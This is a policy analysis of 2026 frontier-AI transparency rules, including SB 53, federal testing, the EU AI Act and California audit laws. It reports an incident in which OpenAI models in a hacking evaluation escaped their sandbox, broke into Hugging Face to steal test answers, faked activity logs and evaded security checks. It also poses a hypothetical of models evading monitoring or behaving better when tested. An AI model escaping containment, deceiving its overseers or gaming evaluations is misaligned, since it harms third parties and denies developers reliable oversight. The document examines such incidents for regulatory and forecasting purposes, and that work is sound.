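On 26 June, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of launching it openly as planned. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a report from 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release. The center argues that a programme isn't really voluntary if the government punishes companies that don't cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached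 much the same conclusion in June.

Both cases are strong evidence that the government can delay or restrict a release, but weaker evidence that a company must let the government test its models. Commerce acted against Fable 5 after a private company found a problem, and OpenAI publicly described a request to limit access. Anthropic's promise to coordinate on future models comes closest to compulsory testing, but Lutnick's summary of the promises doesn't include submitting every new model to CAISI. As of early December 2026, no federal law or order had created a general duty to submit models for testing.

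Harsh enforcement could leave the government with less information, because companies have a reason to share less if findings they volunteer can lead to a shutdown. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that the thresholds for reviewing a model not depend on what companies volunteer.

Two bills in Congress would make testing compulsory, but neither has become law. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers above a training-compute threshold to submit models to the Energy Department before release. The FRONTIER Act would also require testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*.

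### A framework that outsiders can't read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the order's 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Fortune (2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies among those at a White House meeting to review the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers had generally been left out. Fortune's and Stan's accounts may both be right if the White House invited only a few small companies.

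More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. A lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found very little in them about the rules. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

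Even a list of covered models would help forecasters. If the NSA announced that an unnamed company's unreleased model had passed a fixed threshold for hacking ability, outsiders would have one comparable data point on frontier capabilities. They can't get this while both the list and the threshold are secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that independent, federally funded research centers assess models, although these centers could also keep their results classified.

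Government review could also make public trackers less timely. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. If a company with a similar schedule added a 30-day review before announcing a model, the time between first internal use and the announcement would grow to 72 days. The added delay would be shorter if the review overlapped with the company's own tests.

Early access for trusted partners could partly offset this delay. Letting a bank or a power company use a model probably counts as deployment under SB 53, so a large developer would have to publish a transparency report before the general release, though the government's findings stay secret.

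### The reporting duty of 2023

The federal government once required companies to report on models before release. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 covered "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to national security. Developers had to report their training plans, their protection against theft, who held the models' weights and how the models performed in safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

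Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that SB 53 later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters and their locations.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which would restrict Fable 5 two years later, proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Every three months, companies would tell the bureau about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they had carried out or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and each company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

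Under the proposed rule, a company that in March planned a large training run for August would have had to notify the bureau by 15 April, more than three months before training began. The duty did not depend on revenue or on any plan to sell the model, so it would have covered a start-up with no revenue that uses a powerful model only for its own research. Such a start-up may fall outside both SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

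The public would still have seen almost none of what companies reported, because the Defense Production Act generally bars officials from publishing information submitted in confidence unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and the bureau never finalised the proposed rule.

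## A test of incident reporting: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Incident reports could reveal internal models that release-based rules miss, because a model can cause an accident before anyone outside the company has heard of it. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible. If forecasters can learn about internal models through incident reporting rules at all, they should have been able to in this case.

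### What happened and when

OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards and confined them to an environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack another company. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

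The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an AI agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised part of its own research systems; hacking tests resume two days later |
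| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its models were responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish a separate investigation |

For five days, the public knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face but not whose agent it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focuses on the earlier alerts. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some of these alerts "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day it wrote "should have".

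### The definition that three states share

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and Arnold and Llerena note that the three laws define the term identically. In SB 53, the California Legislature listed four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
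2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

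Every category except deception requires actual harm. If a thief copied an unreleased model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be reportable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, lists late amendments that narrowed some categories to actual harm.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI connected its models to the breach on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company had made the news public. A rule that covered escapes that caused no harm could have been much more useful. With the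 same deadline, a report on the sightings in late May would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the break-in.

### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

Illinois's law had not taken effect in July, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so most of the argument was about California's law. Nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its elements in July and found it "far from clear" whether it did.

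The category covers only models above SB 53's training-compute threshold. OpenAI has not published the research model's training compute, but says the model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models. If Sol is above the threshold, the research model probably is too.

**Deception of the developer.** The models got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. Arnold and Llerena think this may count as deceiving OpenAI, but they also consider a more innocent reading, in which the models were just using every available means to solve the task. In July, nobody outside the investigation could tell whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

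Evidence from August makes the innocent reading harder to defend. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents also evaded automated security checks at both companies, but put less effort into avoiding humans. The law only covers deception of the developer, so evading Hugging Face's checks doesn't count, but faking logs that OpenAI's staff might rely on very plausibly does.

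**The evaluation exception.** The breach began during an evaluation, but the law only exempts evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was supposed to measure hacking ability on set tasks. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably doesn't apply, since as far as they knew OpenAI had not even contemplated an attack on a real company. OpenAI could answer that a hacking test is bound to elicit attempts to get around security controls. But the controls in the test belonged to the assigned targets, and the ones that failed were OpenAI's own. Some of the earlier misbehaviour also happened in training runs, which weren't evaluations.

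Arnold and Llerena think **materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest element to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious, and this breach caused far less harm than mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

Whether the breach qualifies depends largely on what "demonstrates" means. If the incident itself has to make a catastrophe more likely, the breach probably doesn't qualify, because Hugging Face contained it. If the incident only has to reveal that the danger was already greater than people thought, the case is much stronger. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said that current models' abilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. But in later tests, OpenAI's models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and software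 that ChatGPT uses. That would reassure customers, but internal models don't always run with those protections, and the one involved in the breach did not.

By the end of August, then, the first two elements looked fairly likely and the answer depended on the third.

State officials were more definite. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Snow spoke 16 days before the two investigations came out, so the finding about faked logs was not yet public.

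Some press reports were equally categorical. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That account omits the deception category, which doesn't require harm, and reads the evaluation exception too broadly. KQED's conclusion may still be right, but only if the incident didn't meet the risk requirement.

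A developer also has to judge whether these elements are met before the state has any facts of its own. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether risk has increased, without the kind of information a report is supposed to provide. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

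### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 55, a company whose model has systemic risk must promptly tell the AI Office about any serious incident, and this duty doesn't depend on proof of deception. However, The Next Web points out that the duty applies only once a company has placed a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model.

GPT-5.6 Sol complicates the case because OpenAI was already selling it. The technical report describes Sol agents running code on a Hugging Face server and copying private data into a public dataset. If Sol was on the EU market, OpenAI may have had to report Sol's part in the breach, which would have been hard to describe honestly without mentioning the other model. OpenAI could argue that the tested version, which had reduced safeguards, was not the product it sells. That argument looks weak because Article 55 is about the underlying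 model, and removing the filters around a model doesn't make it a different one.

OpenAI could also have disputed that the incident was "serious". The Act's definition concerns harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The theft of code and test answers might not count as harm to property.

The Commission could not yet enforce the rule in July. The AI Office later complained that OpenAI's voluntary documents were insufficient, which suggests that European officials were not working from a detailed Article 55 report. Any such report would have gone to the AI Office in confidence.

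### What a required report would have contained

SB 53 requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. OpenAI could probably have complied in a few sentences, saying that between 11 and 13 July two models in an internal evaluation got past its controls and entered another company's systems, that it had stopped the evaluation, and that the incident involved internal use. It wouldn't have had to name the research model or describe its abilities.

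Arnold and Llerena list what such a summary would leave out, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed much of this information in August, in a technical report of more than 30 pages.

The public would not have seen the required report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the Public Records Act, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page for the state's reporting portal, describes submissions as confidential. Members of the public can also use the portal, so Hugging Face could have reported the breach itself, though at first it couldn't have told the state whose model was responsible. The state's annual report on incidents must be anonymised, and the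 first is not due until 2027.

Law enforcement can demand more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. Investigators may eventually publish some of their findings, but not on a schedule forecasters can rely on.

### What forecasters learned about the unreleased model

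Forecasters did learn about the model, and quite quickly. These are the main facts and where they came from:

| What outsiders learned | Date | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent had attacked Hugging Face autonomously | 16 July | Hugging Face's disclosure |
| OpenAI had an unreleased model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 July | OpenAI's first statement |
| OpenAI had never intended to release it, and had now deactivated it | 28 July | An update to that statement |
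| Its reinforcement learning had begun in May or June | 26 August | OpenAI's blog post |
| It was comparable in scale to Sol, and OpenAI had trained it partly for persistence and for working with other agents | 26 August | OpenAI's technical report |
| Only a small number of staff had used it, for internal research | 26 August | OpenAI's technical report |
| OpenAI had another internal model from the same family as Astra, its next release | 26 August | OpenAI's technical report |
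| Agents had faked parts of their activity logs | 26 August | METR and Redwood Research |

None of this came from a report to a government. Hugging Face chose to disclose the attack, OpenAI chose to identify its models, and METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI also limited their work to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded, so they couldn't say much about the warning signs in May.

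OpenAI (2026) first called the model a "pre-release model" on 21 July, which was misleading for anyone tracking releases because many readers would have expected a launch. A week later, the company clarified that it was an internal research prototype.

Epoch AI could list the model based on OpenAI's statements, but without its training compute. "Comparable in scale" might refer to the number of parameters or to the computing used in training, and OpenAI didn't specify which. The company also didn't publish a set of benchmark scores that would place the model on the Capabilities Index. Its figures for the hacking test mostly describe the test itself, such as the 198 of 898 tasks that none of its models had solved before the incident.

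A forecaster can still learn something from the two comparisons with Sol. If the research model was about the same size and more capable, OpenAI had probably found better training methods or spent more on reinforcement learning. A forecaster would need the compute figure to tell which. The comparisons also don't measure coding uplift, though a model that only a few researchers used can't have sped up the rest of the company much.

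Agents running the research model were active by 26 June, and the public learned of the model on 21 July, 25 days later. That delay is short compared with those for earlier models. But OpenAI never meant to release this one, so the public might never have heard of it without the accident.

OpenAI's disclosure also led other companies to look for similar cases. At the August hearing, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), an Anthropic manager said the breach had prompted the company to review 141,000 of its test logs. It found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed incidents. Anthropic had not noticed its cases before, and a duty to report the incidents a company discovers doesn't help if the company doesn't look for them.

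Companies also differ in how much they volunteer. In late July, Fortune (2026) described Hugging Face's 23-page account of the attack, at a time when OpenAI had added only seven bullet points to its original post. In September, Mission Local cited a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident from May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. A forecaster who counts public incidents is therefore partly measuring which companies searched their logs and chose to disclose what they found.

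### OpenAI's request to extend SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Under the proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

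The Hugging Face breach fits that description almost perfectly. The proposal would cover models long before release, and it drops the requirements for injury and deception. But the quoted text would require monitoring without specifying what companies must report or to whom. A company could watch its internal models closely under such a rule and tell forecasters nothing new. The definition also depends on harm to a third party, so it might not cover an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during the same period, only read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems.

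Quiroz-Gutierrez reports another objection, from the technology executive Darren Kimura, that the rule could protect OpenAI's lead because smaller competitors may not be able to afford the extra monitoring and security that OpenAI can. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards take a lot of engineering work and computing. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rule only to large developers, though that would repeat SB 53's gap for start-ups without revenue.

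Other proposals would give outsiders more information. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report events that are unexpected or that reveal advanced abilities, even when nobody is harmed. To limit the burden, they would allow later deadlines for less urgent incidents and let companies anonymise and combine reports. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a legal requirement to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Forecasters would learn the most about an internal model from Delangue's proposal, but the records could also contain trade secrets and usable attack methods.

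OpenAI made its request ten days before the end of California's legislative session, and Constantin reported doubts that lawmakers could act in time. Lawmakers don't appear to have changed SB 53's incident rules by early December. In September, OpenAI backed four other California bills, which the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* says cover safety assessments, AI auditors, children's chatbots and biological threats. Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary framework for independent safety assessments, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

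Wiener thinks the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), a press release from early September, Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked companies to agree on a slower pace of development, with independent verification. Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

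The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection scheduled a review of the law for 27 October, titled *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*. Two weeks after that date, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

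## What developers have published and whether it can be checked

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so large developers have been publishing documents under it for almost a year. Anyone can read their frameworks and system cards, but incident reports go to the state confidentially. Some system cards contain figures that forecasters have used. Companies mostly included those figures by choice, and outsiders can check very few of them.

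### Compliance documents and voluntary policies

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. It covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also describes how Anthropic protects its models' weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy from 2023, and said this policy may go beyond the law or differ from it in other ways.

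On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework written for both SB 53 and the EU code. It covers a similar list of risks and adds harmful manipulation. OpenAI still bases its own practices, including those that go further than the law, on its older Preparedness Framework.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. If the company keeps a separate voluntary policy, it can weaken that policy without violating this requirement. The state can therefore enforce only the commitments the company chose to put in the SB 53 framework.

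This division probably leaves companies most free to drop the measurements that forecasters most want, those of how much AI speeds up AI research. Neither company's announcement lists faster AI research among the risks that its compliance framework covers. The voluntary policies do address it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement, and Anthropic's policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework both have thresholds for AI research and development. A company might still discuss the subject in its compliance document, under loss of control.

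### What the documents say about particular models

The table compares documents from three developers. Two are for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in February 2026. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview came out in April, and OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach followed in August.

| Document | Training compute | Benchmark results | Results for an unreleased model | Date internal use began | AI's contribution to research |
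|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview system card | No | Yes | Yes, for Mythos Preview itself | 24 February 2026 | About 4x, from a staff survey |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex system card | No | Yes | No | No | Scores on research tasks |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face technical report | No | Mostly one hacking test | Yes, for the research prototype | No exact date | No |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro model card | No | Yes | No | No | Scores on research tasks |

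Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules require companies to publish any of these five items. Every useful entry in the table is something a company chose to publish and could leave out next time without breaking either law.

The two documents with results for unreleased models both came out in unusual circumstances. Anthropic published one to explain why it had decided that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, and OpenAI published the other to explain an accident. The February documents are closer to what a forecaster can expect from an ordinary launch, which is test results for a model that is already on sale.

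Scores on research tasks help somewhat in estimating when AI will automate research, because they show whether a model can do some parts of the work. Only the Anthropic card includes a figure for how much faster the company's staff work, and that figure, 4x, is disputed.

Anthropic has not regularly updated the 4x figure in its later documents. The summary of its September system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes AI's effect on the pace of research in words. Readers who follow one company can learn something from changes in its assessments. In the same summary, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

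Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing before release, the models helped Anthropic's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" and wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These results confirm that staff were using the models for real work before the public could. But Greenblatt's objection about the charting tool also applies to the migrations, which the engineers would never have attempted without AI.

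According to the announcement, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. A tracker that counted product names would record this single advance twice.

The 5.2 system card is more detailed. It includes Anthropic's capability index and a report from METR on what Mythos 5.2 can do, according to the contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review by a writer who covers most such documents. Anthropic publishes more on this subject than any other company, but in one heading Mowshowitz accuses it of gaslighting readers about "Autonomy Threat Model 2", Anthropic's label for the risk from automated research.

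### How much of this is due to the law?

SB 53 has probably not changed much about what developers publish. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other leading companies already followed, and pointed to its own system cards. The clearest new documents to result from the law are the compliance frameworks.

The law may do more by limiting how far companies can cut back on disclosure, since independent scores suggest that they had already become more secretive by the time it took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored leading developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its training data and computing. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14 each. The large frontier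 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were in the middle.

Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues added new indicators for 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages cover different sets of companies and partly different questions. The 2025 scores alone are better evidence, and they show that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release. Training compute is also missing from all four documents in the table, so SB 53 doesn't seem to have changed that in its first months.

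IBM's score shows a risk in using such an index to judge progress. IBM's models are some way behind the frontier, and a company with less to hide from competitors can publish its methods more easily. A forecaster would learn more from a few extra disclosures by Anthropic or OpenAI than from a perfect score for IBM.

For the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, outside experts graded eight companies on their safety practices, including how much they share with the public. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The grades combine what companies do with what they disclose, so they can't show whether a particular published figure is complete or accurate.

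### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation that a company had broken its own framework came roughly five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this classification required extra safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

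OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It had acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had intended the extra safeguards only for models that combined high hacking ability with the ability to act on their own for long periods. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had the second ability, a conclusion it based partly on indirect tests.

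OpenAI's staff may have intended the narrower meaning all along. The distinction makes sense, because a model that can hack but can't carry out a long plan is less likely to get out of control. But the public had only the text, and OpenAI explained the narrower meaning when it was releasing a model that would not have met the broader one. A law that enforces companies' own promises gives them a reason to write those promises loosely. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can ask a court to decide what the promises mean.

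The dispute showed that public frameworks have some use. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation because OpenAI had published both the rule and the classification that seemed to trigger it. Nobody outside a company could make such an accusation using an internal-use risk summary. Forecasters also learned that OpenAI considered the model highly capable at hacking but not at long autonomous work, which is useful to know even if they doubt the tests.

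### False statements and the good-faith exception

California's SB 53 gives readers one legal reason to believe what developers publish. It bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. The law firm ZwillGen has warned developers that misleading disclosures could now bring civil liability.

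The ban doesn't apply to a company's statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes a model is harmless, even though staff have reported otherwise, would meet the first condition but probably fail the second.

In a hypothetical case, a company runs 200 tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the model succeeds in three. If the company writes in its system card that the model never evaded monitoring, the statement is false. If it writes that the model "could not reliably evade monitoring", the statement is true, though many readers would want to know about the three successes. The Attorney General would have to argue that omitting them was misleading and that it mattered.

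Suppose the company reports all 200 results accurately, but the model recognised the tests and behaved better than usual, so the company's conclusion about risk is wrong. The exception would protect the company as long as its staff had no good reason to suspect this. That seems fair, since the company would otherwise be safest saying as little as possible. But the ban is aimed at dishonesty, and a forecaster also has to worry about honest measurements that are badly wrong.

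SB 53's ban also doesn't cover most of the figures that forecasters want. An exaggerated estimate of how much a model helps with coding, or a flattering score on a software benchmark, isn't obviously a statement about catastrophic risk. The ban could apply if the company used the figure in an argument about risk, as Anthropic did when it considered whether AI was doubling the pace of its research. Laws against misleading investors or customers might also apply.

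### Penalties

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives failing to publish or update a framework as one example of a violation. Others are making a banned false statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, and failing to follow the framework. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a start-up with little revenue could break the ban on false statements and owe nothing under SB 53.

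Anthropic's revenue is about $46 billion a year, or $1 million roughly every 11 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be about $1.4 billion. A company that broke SB 53 many times might pay several penalties, but those fines alone are unlikely to change its decisions.

The threat of an investigation may matter more. Companies that sell to banks and governments don't want an attorney general reading their internal messages or accusing them of lying about safety. But this threat works only if the attorney general finds out that something is wrong, and a false statement in a system card can be impossible to detect just by reading it.

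Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make rules about the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the final version, only the Legislature can change them.

### Who could tell the state about a false report

The staff who ran the tests are best placed to spot a misleading system card. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

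Large developers must also let people report concerns internally and anonymously, and must give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report on whistleblower disclosures, using combined and anonymous information.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests whether a model can escape its controls is probably covered, but an engineer on the training team who notices that a published test result is wrong may not be. Contractors are not covered. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted.

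The title of Winshell's article is a slight exaggeration. California's general whistleblower law already protects most employees who report a suspected violation of state law to the authorities, so the engineer isn't defenceless. SB 53 adds the most protection for risk staff who see a serious danger that may not be illegal. There is still a gap in protection for contractors, whom AI companies often use for testing.

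None of this protects an employee who wants to tell the public how fast research is going. If a new internal model triples the team's output, that is neither a violation nor, by itself, a specific danger. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists or forecasters among the people employees can safely report to.

### "Trust but verify"

The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the governor's expert working group. Ziosi and co-authors use it in their Carnegie report to explain the design of SB 53. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, because the companies have most of the expertise. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

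The argument for this approach is that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be useless or harmful, but waiting for certainty could leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Given that aim, the law makes sense even if the public documents contain few numbers, as long as officials get good information and can test it.

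SB 53 is much weaker on verification than on trust. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute fits that prediction well, since it began when a watchdog compared two public documents.

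Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the act, SB 53, "partial" on transparency and security but only "vague" on accountability, safety and governance. It credits the law with producing a large volume of disclosure, but names the lack of required independent audits as a main weakness in accountability.

Ziosi and co-authors are more hopeful, and call SB 53 a critical first step. Besides better information about incidents, they want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. How well the law works will also depend on how the state implements it, including which companies it covers and how much detail their frameworks need. Officials can check compliance if a framework specifies the test, the passing score and the date, but a commitment as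 vague as "we test for dangerous capabilities" is almost impossible to break.

Few people know this field well, so a state that wants independent experts will often be choosing among people who have worked for AI companies or soon might. The Carnegie report's contributors are an example. Since working on it, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential reports. They finished their work on the report before changing jobs, and the moves are not evidence of bias.

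### California's new audit laws

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set rules for people who carry out independent audits of AI. Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organisations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing them. The criteria must cover technical expertise and independence. A company may pay market rates to the organisation that assesses it, but the payment can't depend on the result.

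The law expressly says that developers don't have to use one of these organisations, but it gives them a modest reason to do so. If a developer is sued over harm from an AI system, the court can take into account an audit that followed the recognised standards, though the audit wouldn't settle the case.

An earlier, stronger version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and directed the state to develop minimum safety standards. Amendments on 24 August removed both provisions. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, welcomed the amendments but still called the rest of the bill premature. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the trade association also worried about California having its own auditing system while national and international standards were unfinished. OpenAI supported both laws.

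The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors can audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to report their results and the evidence for them, suggest remedies for any deficiencies, and state whether the company has followed its internal safety rules. They must also describe any important information or access they lacked.

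Such an audit report could greatly help an outsider decide whether to believe a system card. The auditor must give it to the audited company, but the law doesn't require the auditor or the state to publish it. The public register will contain auditors' names, qualifications and procedures. SB 813 likewise requires verification organisations to report each year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods and funding, with redactions, but doesn't require them to report what they found at any company.

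Lawmakers also relaxed AB 1405's rules on auditor independence. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. It still requires a company's former employees to wait 12 months before auditing anything in which they had an important role.

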